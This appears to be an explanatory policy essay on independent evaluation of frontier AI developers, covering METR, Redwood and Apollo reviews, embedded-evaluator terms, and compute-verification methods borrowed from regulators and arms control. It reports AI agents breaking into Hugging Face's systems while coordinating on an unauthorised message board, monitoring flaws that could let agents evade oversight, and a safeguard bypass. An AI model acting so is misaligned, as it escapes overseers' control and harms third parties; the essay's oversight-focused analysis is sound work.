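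Evaluators learn more from a company's documents when they can compare the public version with a private one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

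Evaluators can also test a model over the internet and send the developer written questions. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In September, METR had ten business days of remote access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR (2026) says the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own policy thresholds.

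Written answers can make test results more credible, although they come from the company under review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's replies to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

Remote testers may also lose access before the product is final. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that short deadlines and limited access are common, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

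### Two reviews at OpenAI's offices

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises.

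METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let an agent avoid monitoring or get around restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected safeguards in live use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

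The findings describe the monitoring system as of July 21 or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review. The review is good evidence that the earlier system had flaws, but outsiders can't tell from the summary how much risk remained in December. The UK institute had faced the same problem with GPT-5.5 while testing remotely. In both cases the evaluators needed a second round of tests, and working on site at the company did not guarantee one. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was not intended to give the public full transparency.

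METR lists a similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The other review at OpenAI concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher working under contract to METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three examined how the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI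 and Hugging Face incident*.

OpenAI at first allowed two days and then invited the team back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three team members still had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days on site and later remote access to the same records would both have helped with this.

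### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

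This review came closer than the others to a claim about training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was "confident" that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR's conclusion is useful independent evidence about a trend, but it rests on data that Anthropic supplied and doesn't establish how much compute went into any particular model. The trend would have looked much the same if Anthropic had left a few percent of one run out of its data.

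Readers have to take much of these reviews on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Unlike in the pilot at OpenAI, METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

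### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

While METR was studying Anthropic's data, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much broader access. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with sustained access to a company's internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to admit them too, with "employee-like access".

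Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what such evaluators would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
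- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only to protect certain critical interests, within a time limit.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers is an exception.

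The letter warns that embedded evaluation cannot meet every need for oversight, and asks companies for more public disclosure as well.

#### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

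METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

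According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its examiners. Still, the programme's terms come close to meeting the Forum's fifth condition. METR's November report came from the earlier project, so it isn't evidence of how these terms work in practice.

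METR's staff still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If "architecture" includes the number of active parameters, they can't calculate training compute from the model's size and the number of training tokens. They might be able to calculate it from chip-hours and utilisation instead, if the internal systems they can access include the cluster's logs.

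#### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, gives the individual terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide | Other terms |
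|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, selected staff | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
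| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, selected researchers | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

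One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records that show no attempts can't prove this claim, which is as hard to prove as a claim of completeness, and an evaluator who sees only selected models and records can say little about the rest.

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, a part of training that developers can easily undercount. But the assessment is meant to find bad behaviour, and samples are enough for that. To check compute, METR would need totals for the whole run.

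The publication terms are better than in the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Critics replied that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

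OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its agreements are reasonable research collaborations, but evaluators will learn little from them about whether OpenAI kept a particular promise unless the promise falls within one of the four scopes.

### What presence added

Reviewers at the companies' offices found things that documents would probably not have shown. Evaluators can learn what a monitoring system's designers intended from a written description, but the METR and Redwood researchers could also read the code and look for ways around it. The timing of an evaluation also matters. Apollo Research argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

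But most of this came from access to live systems, not from being in the room. OpenAI could have let the two researchers log in from Berkeley. It kept the devices on its premises to prevent leaks, so having the researchers on site helped OpenAI's security at least as much as it helped their work. An evaluator who can't travel should therefore ask for access to the same systems over a secure connection before settling for documents.

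Internal messages can show what staff thought before anyone prepared an answer for an evaluator, and their dates are hard to change afterwards if several people have copies, but they can also be weak evidence. At Anthropic, METR saw the results of informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

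The length of a review probably matters more than its location. METR said its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during its eleven-week review, and a team with only two days would have had to publish its first impression.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can point an evaluator to records that nobody thought to offer. Von Arx says they "help you find your blind spots". This works only if the evaluator chooses whom to interview and speaks to them alone. If a developer omits a training job from its declaration, the engineer who ran it may be the only person likely to mention it, and a manager who picks the interviewees can leave that engineer out.

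Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are stricter. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though OpenAI notes that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has some merit, since an informal remark is weak evidence until someone finds a record that supports it. OpenAI can refuse to confirm a true statement, but Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

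Firings may also make staff hesitate to talk. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in connection with an outside safety collaboration. He does not judge whether the firings were justified, but expects them to discourage others. All three fired employees have criticised the November agreements.

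Employees who speak to outside evaluators have limited legal protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so an employee who confides in one may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator should find out before the first interview what staff may lawfully disclose, and tell them.

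### Narrow access and trade secrets

The companies' main fear is that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. This is plausible, since METR has staff inside Anthropic and is also assessing OpenAI. To manage the risk, METR uses six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a small group within the organisation (METR, 2026). METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

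The same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk. After METR's November report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster and so worsen the risks METR was concerned about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

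His argument justifies withholding evidence from the public, but not from an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. Rules about what information may leave the company, such as requiring evaluators to use company devices and redacting reports before publication, protect secrets while letting the evaluator see everything relevant. Limiting the evaluator to approved staff and selected records also protects secrets, but it weakens the findings, and readers can't tell what the evaluator would have found without those limits.

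Another drawback of relying on voluntary cooperation is that a company that can withdraw has some influence over the evaluator, even without editorial control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have withdrawn at any time from METR's review in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR mentioned redactions explicitly only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

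### Data handling

None of these projects had data handling as its main subject. Apollo will see training data in order to judge whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and nobody's published scope includes checking licences or the removal of personal data. Evaluators could confirm a fair amount about both with ordinary audit methods, mostly without visiting the company:

| Claim | What the evaluator can examine | What may stay hidden |
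|---|---|---|
| The developer had the right to use its sources | Contracts, download logs, and the source record for each document in a random sample | Data that never entered the records |
| A filter removed prohibited material | The filter's code, its logs, and a test with planted documents | Material unlike the test documents |
| The developer removed personal data | An automated scan for names, addresses and phone numbers, and deletion records | Details the scan does not recognise, and old backups |
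| Only certain people could reach the data or the weights | Account lists, access logs, and an attempt to log in without permission | Copies kept elsewhere, and logs that an administrator has edited |

Sampling works well for detecting common problems. Suppose the training set of 2 × 10^13 tokens in the earlier example consists of 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the evaluator picks 300 documents at random and finds a valid source record for each, the formula used for re-execution gives about 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the documents lack one.

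One percent of that training set is still 200 million documents. If one document in 10,000 came from a pirated library, the training set would contain 2 million of them, but a sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including any. The evaluator would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. Searching the whole dataset for known titles or phrases works better for rare material. The developer's staff can run the search on their own machines while the evaluator watches, so no data has to leave those machines.

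An evaluator can test a data filter by writing 300 documents of the prohibited kind, adding them to a copy of the raw data and running the filter. If the filter removes all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of documents like them. The evaluator should then check that the filter's code is the version recorded in the training logs, since the developer may have improved the filter after training.

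Promises about customers' data are harder to check, because Anthropic keeps customer data off limits and the Forum's letter accepts such exceptions. An evaluator can test such a promise without access to customer data by opening an ordinary account, choosing the setting that forbids training on its contents, and typing in a unique invented sentence. If that sentence later turns up in a training set, the developer has broken its promise. Its absence is weaker evidence that the promise was kept, because the developer may have trained on other accounts.

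All of these tests assume that the developer trained on the dataset it presents for review. Repeating parts of the training run can help confirm this, as can commitments made before training.

Public disclosures give evaluators little to start from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers had added companies and questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about subjects including training data and training compute. The index does not test whether the disclosures are true.

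The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, developers list the web domains from which they collected the most content. Website owners can compare this list with their own records of visits by the developer's crawler, the program that downloads pages. These records are independent evidence of which sites the developer collected from, but they can't show whether it trained on the pages.

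### No data centre in scope

The published scope of these reviews does not include any data centres. The evaluators examined models, code, records and people, and worked from their own offices or the developer's. Even the Forum's conditions would not ordinarily extend access to data centres, because they cover the physical spaces open to senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and those employees rarely have a reason to enter a server hall.

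An evaluator embedded in a company's office can still help check its compute. If their access extends that far, METR's staff at Anthropic could search the scheduler for jobs that the company left out of its compute total, match them to invoices from Amazon or Google, and ask the engineers about any that did not match. This would be a good test for bookkeeping errors and selective answers, but it would not reveal a cluster that the company had kept out of its systems.

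## Deciding when remote assessment is enough

A visit to a data centre is worthwhile only if it could change the evaluator's conclusion. Medicines regulators, certification bodies and nuclear inspectors have rules for deciding when that is likely, and AI evaluators can borrow from these rules.

### Medicines and food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects factories in person. When the COVID-19 pandemic restricted travel, the agency examined many businesses remotely, and it kept the practice afterwards. FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), a non-binding guidance document, covers demands to see the records of drug makers, medical device makers and food importers, as well as voluntary sessions by live video or screen sharing.

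The FDA does not count a remote assessment of a factory as an inspection, because an inspection generally means that its officers physically enter the premises. A remote check of a food importer's records does function as an inspection, under a different section of the same federal law. This makes sense because the officer is checking whether the importer has vetted its foreign suppliers. The evidence is mostly paperwork, and an officer would learn little more by reading it in the importer's office.

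The FDA chooses between remote assessment and inspection according to risk. It considers a site's location and inspection history, the complexity of the product and manufacturing process, and any limits on travel. In a guide for its own staff, the FDA (2025) adds the time since the last inspection and the resources available. It has also suggested remote assessment for sites with a history of compliance that are named in product applications. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools*, reports that the agency has since finalised guidance on using such tools in place of some visits to drug factories named in pending applications. The FDA always makes the choice itself and does not accept companies' requests for remote assessment.

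Drug and device makers must hand over any records that the FDA could have inspected on site, and if they refuse, the agency may treat their products as adulterated. They can decline live video, the remote method closest to a visit, but the FDA can then send an inspector. An AI evaluator with no right of entry could not insist on a visit if a company declined video.

Some steps still need a site visit. If the FDA inspects a site after a remote assessment, it confirms any problems it saw remotely before adding them to the official list of inspection findings. If it takes regulatory action after a remote assessment, it generally inspects the site to confirm that the company has fixed the problem. Under the staff guide, the FDA's receipt for records must state that it does not affirm that the records are complete or accurate.

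Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Plans to Continue Remote Regulatory Assessments* reports that the FDA carried out more than 1,470 remote assessments of domestic businesses and 600 of foreign ones in two years. These figures show that remote assessment is practical on a large scale, but they do not measure how much it misses compared with in-person visits.

AI evaluators could compare remote and on-site assessment by having separate teams assess the same sites each way. Suppose the remote team finds 12 problems, the visiting team finds 15, and 9 are on both lists. The remote team caught 60 percent of what the visitors found. If the two teams' chances of noticing a problem are independent, the total number of problems is about 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20, so about two were missed by both teams. The true number is probably higher, because problems that are hard to see remotely may also be hard to see on site.

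### Audits of management systems

Many companies pay a certification body to audit their management systems, which are the policies and procedures they use to control things such as quality or security. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI management systems. Accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies are competent.

The International Accreditation Forum, or IAF (2025), an association of accreditation bodies, has rules for audits that use video, remote access to records and similar technology. The latest version has applied since January 30, 2026. Auditors must identify and document the risks to the audit, and report how much they used the technology and how well it worked. The IAF does not limit how much of an audit can be remote.

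Both sides must agree to the technology beforehand. If they cannot, the auditor has to use other methods, usually a visit. AI evaluators, by contrast, get either remote access or no access if they and the developer cannot agree on a visit.

The IAF also lets an auditor treat an online workplace as a "virtual site", unless the work must be done in a physical environment, such as a warehouse or a testing laboratory. This would probably cover engineers who write training code from home, but it would not cover staff who install and repair chips in a data centre, because the IAF excludes the installation and repair of physical products.

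In July 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC added requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces them. Before any remote audit, the certification body must analyse the risks by considering six factors:

- the technical infrastructure on both sides;
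- the client's sector;
- the type of audit, from the first one to recertification;
- the competence of the people taking part;
- how well earlier remote audits of the client went;
- the scope of the certificate.

If the certification body finds an unacceptable risk to the audit's effectiveness, it must not audit remotely. But the certification body decides which risks are unacceptable, and the client pays its fees. None of the six factors directly addresses the client's motive to deceive. The omission is reasonable for an audit of procedures, but an evaluator checking a disputed compute figure would need to add that factor.

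The more general standard for certification bodies, which the same checklist reproduces, requires on-site audits every year. A note in it adds that an "on-site" audit can include remote access to electronic sites that hold relevant information. A certificate could therefore rest partly on an "on-site" audit in which nobody saw a server. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), a guide to remote auditing, states more clearly that remote methods are not intended to replace on-site ones. It also states that an auditor at one of a company's sites can use remote methods to audit another. An evaluator who reads a data centre's dashboards from the developer's office is using remote methods in this way.

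### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons. It uses cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors, many of which send data to the agency automatically. This evidence is more independent than a company's records because the agency controls the instruments and authenticates their data.

The IAEA decides how closely to watch a site partly by quantity and time. The quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time is how soon the agency aims to detect a diversion, which depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon. It is about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year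 for natural or low-enriched uranium.

An AI evaluator could set goals in the same way, for example by using the EU threshold of 10^25 operations as the quantity that matters. The 67,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could reach that threshold in just over four days at 40 percent utilisation. An evaluator who visits once a year cannot detect this in time, so the site needs either instruments that report continuously or records that nobody can alter afterwards.

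IAEA inspectors still visit nuclear sites that have remote instruments, usually measuring the stock of material about once a year. They also service the instruments, compare the building with its declared design and wipe surfaces to collect traces of undeclared work. Remote instruments reduce the number of routine visits but depend on the visits for their credibility.

Remote checks also depend on the host's cooperation. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of its cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. The agency knew at once that it had lost the cameras, but it was much harder to establish what Iran had made while they were off. The agency later said that it had lost continuous knowledge of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it.

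### Three inspections or seven

Even good measurements do not settle how much doubt is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union found this out when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union could both detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance. Underground tests were harder to identify because their tremors could resemble those of small earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. In December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans, who had earlier asked for as many as 20, came down to seven in early 1963, but the two sides got no closer.

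Suppose a country has 40 unexplained tremors a year, one of them from a secret test, and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections have a 7.5 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 17.5 percent chance. If the country conducts one such test every year for five years, the chance of catching at least one is 32 percent with three inspections a year and 62 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors.

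Whether 62 percent is enough and 32 percent too little depends on how much harm a secret test could do, how much a cheater would fear exposure and how much spying an inspection would allow, rather than on the seismology. President Kennedy had to persuade a sceptical Senate, and Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The treaty included no inspections. The three governments had limited their promise to what each could check from a distance. Similarly, if AI evaluators and governments can't get the access needed to verify a broad claim, they can agree on a narrower one that remote evidence supports.

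### What existing AI rules require

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | How the audit works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and report mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
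| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful for describing remote assessments because two reports labeled "independently audited" may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues count computing hardware as one of three sources of risk, alongside digital systems and governance, and want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute. One way they suggest to protect secrets is to have a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They could do this in an office, but an audit that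 rules out deception about the amount of compute would need evidence about the machines, either from visits or from hardware that the auditors have good reason to trust.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention entering a data centre. The national authorities that supervise AI products have a general power to make unannounced on-site inspections, and the Act lets them exercise it remotely.

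Article 92 is well suited to testing what a model can do, but less suited to checking how much compute was used to train it. Source code can show how a training program works, but not how long it ran or on how many chips. To check those, the Commission would still need the cluster's logs, which may come only from the developer.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required annual outside audits. SB 53, which became law in 2025, instead requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors took part in their risk assessments. It does not require a visit to a data centre, so a developer can comply by reporting a limited remote review, as long as it describes the review accurately.

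Any law that requires an "independent audit" leaves a similar gap unless it specifies which claim the auditor must check and what access the auditor gets to check it. An auditor hired to confirm that a company follows its published safety policy might do the job properly without asking where the company's chips are.

### Six criteria

Evaluators of AI training can combine the rules from other fields with the technical evidence about clusters. The six criteria in this table are a synthesis, not the policy of any organisation:

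| Criterion | Remote assessment may be enough if | The evaluator should seek a visit if |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | A missed violation would mean a late or incorrect report | A missed violation could contribute to a disaster |
| Motive to conceal | The developer would gain little from a false claim | A false claim would avoid a costly duty or win a military advantage |
| Independence of evidence | A party with different interests holds matching records | Every important record comes from the developer |
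| Completeness | The claim is about one declared run | The claim is that no other large run took place |
| Control of the hardware | An unrelated company runs the machines | The developer or its government runs them |
| Triggers | Nothing important has changed since the last check | An agreed warning sign has appeared |

Severity determines how much doubt is tolerable, and the next four criteria determine how much doubt remains after the remote work. An evaluator should compare the two rather than count the answers in each column. A visit might be unnecessary for a claim with severe consequences if the other evidence is excellent, and it adds little for a minor claim even when the evidence is poor.

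The motive to conceal deserves particular attention because it changes what a clean result means. Let p be the chance, before any checks, that a developer is hiding a large job, and d the chance that the checks would detect it. If an honest developer always passes, the chance that something is hidden after a clean result is:

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the remote checks would detect 60 percent of hidden jobs. If a developer has little to gain from hiding a job, the evaluator might start with a 2 percent probability that it is hiding one, and a clean result lowers this to 0.8 percent. If the developer has a strong motive, the evaluator might start at 30 percent, and the same result lowers this only to about 15 percent.

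The second developer would also try harder to evade the checks. If its efforts reduced the detection rate to 10 percent, a clean result would leave a 28 percent chance of a hidden job, so the remote checks would have achieved almost nothing. A visit that caught 80 percent of the remaining cases would lower the chance to about 7 percent if it also found nothing.

Nobody can measure these starting probabilities precisely, but writing them down lets a reader who thinks 30 percent is unfair to the developer try another figure and see whether the conclusion changes. Whoever decides whether 7 percent is low enough should be answerable to the public that bears the risk.

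### What should trigger a visit

A remote assessment that was sufficient can become insufficient within months. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings and to treat a finding as out of date when an assumption no longer holds. They recommend a new review after events such as a major release or a serious incident. The general standard for certification bodies allows short-notice or unannounced audits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended certificate. The certification body has to tell its clients in advance the circumstances in which it might use them.

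Evaluators of AI training could agree on similar triggers with the developer and the operator:

| Warning sign | What to do remotely first | When to visit |
|---|---|---|
| The compute account has a gap of more than 10^25 operations | Check job and failure logs, and repeat some segments | The explanation rests only on the developer's records |
| Fewer chips respond from a site than before | Ask for repair and shipping records | The operator cannot account for the missing chips |
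| A meter or network tap stops reporting | Compare the readings of nearby devices | The gap is long enough to hide a job that matters |
| An employee or supplier reports an undeclared job | Speak to the person alone, and trace payments | The report concerns machines that are missing from the records |
| The operator says it has fixed a serious fault in the equipment | Review the repair records | The fix affects evidence that the evaluator relies on |

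The remote step should have a deadline. If a tap on the 67,000-chip cluster is silent for an hour, about 10^23 operations could go undetected, so the evaluator can reasonably wait for the maintenance log. After four days, the figure is nearly 10^25, and somebody should visit the site and check the cable, the seals and the number of chips.

Refusing to admit the evaluator after an agreed trigger should have a consequence, or the trigger is of little use. A certification body must suspend the certificate of a client that does not allow audits as often as the rules require. An evaluator of AI training usually has no certificate to suspend, but if the contract allows, it can withdraw its earlier conclusion and publish the reason.

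### A small developer on rented chips

Suppose a start-up declares that it trained a model on 800 rented chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilisation the run used about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The start-up wants to show that the run was below the EU threshold of 10^25.

The cloud provider's billing record is almost enough to show that the start-up stayed below the threshold. Even if every chip ran at full speed for all 60 days, the total would be 4.1 × 10^24 operations. Using 8-bit numbers could double the speed and bring the total to 8.3 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. The evaluator doesn't need to know the utilisation, see the code or trust the start-up's logs.

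The start-up might have rented more chips elsewhere. To reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, it would have needed another 5.8 million chip-hours, about five times what it declared. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the extra rental would have cost about $17 million, compared with $3.5 million for the declared run. A small company would have trouble hiding a payment of that size from its accountant. The evaluator should therefore check the start-up's bank records and accounts, and ask whether any investor or partner supplied free computing.

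Remote assessment is enough here, provided the cloud provider has no stake in the start-up. A visit would show the evaluator a hall full of other customers' machines and would not reveal whether the start-up also used a second provider. If the start-up's model performs far better than others trained with a similar amount of compute, another company's model may have contributed to it. The evaluator should then ask for the training data and the starting weights, which it could also do remotely.

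### A frontier developer with its own cluster

Whether remote assessment is enough for a large developer depends on what the developer claims. If the owner of the 67,000 chips says it trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and accepts all the legal duties that follow, the evaluator needs to confirm little more than the declared run, because the model is already above the thresholds in Europe, California and New York and an undeclared extra job would not change that. Repeating some segments of the run, comparing the logs with electricity records and interviewing staff may be enough.

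A developer's claim that it trained no other large model, or that it has stopped training, is harder to check. The developer controls the building, the chips and the logs. It may also have a strong commercial motive, and the earlier compute account left 3 × 10^25 operations unexplained. Every criterion that depends on independent evidence supports a site visit.

The first visit can be modest. Suppose the site holds 70,000 chips in servers of eight, 3,000 chips more than the developer declared. Then 375 of the site's 8,750 servers are missing from the developer's list. A remote evaluator who samples from the list will never find one of them. An inspector who picks 100 servers at random in the halls and checks their serial numbers against the list has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that is not on it.

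The inspector should also choose entries from the list and ask to see those servers. This would expose listed chips that don't exist, which a developer could invent to make a small cluster look capable of a large declared run. During the same visit, the inspector could trace the network cables, install power meters and ask what is behind any locked doors.

After that, the evaluator can work mostly remotely and return on random dates. If a violation takes 90 days and inspectors would recognise it on sight, three random visits a year have a 57 percent chance of catching it, and seven have an 86 percent chance. But if the developer uses the whole cluster for a forbidden job of 10^25 operations, the job takes just over four days, and seven visits have only an 8 percent chance of coinciding with it. Visits are good for finding equipment, which stays in place, but they usually miss short jobs,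 so the evaluator needs continuous records to detect those.

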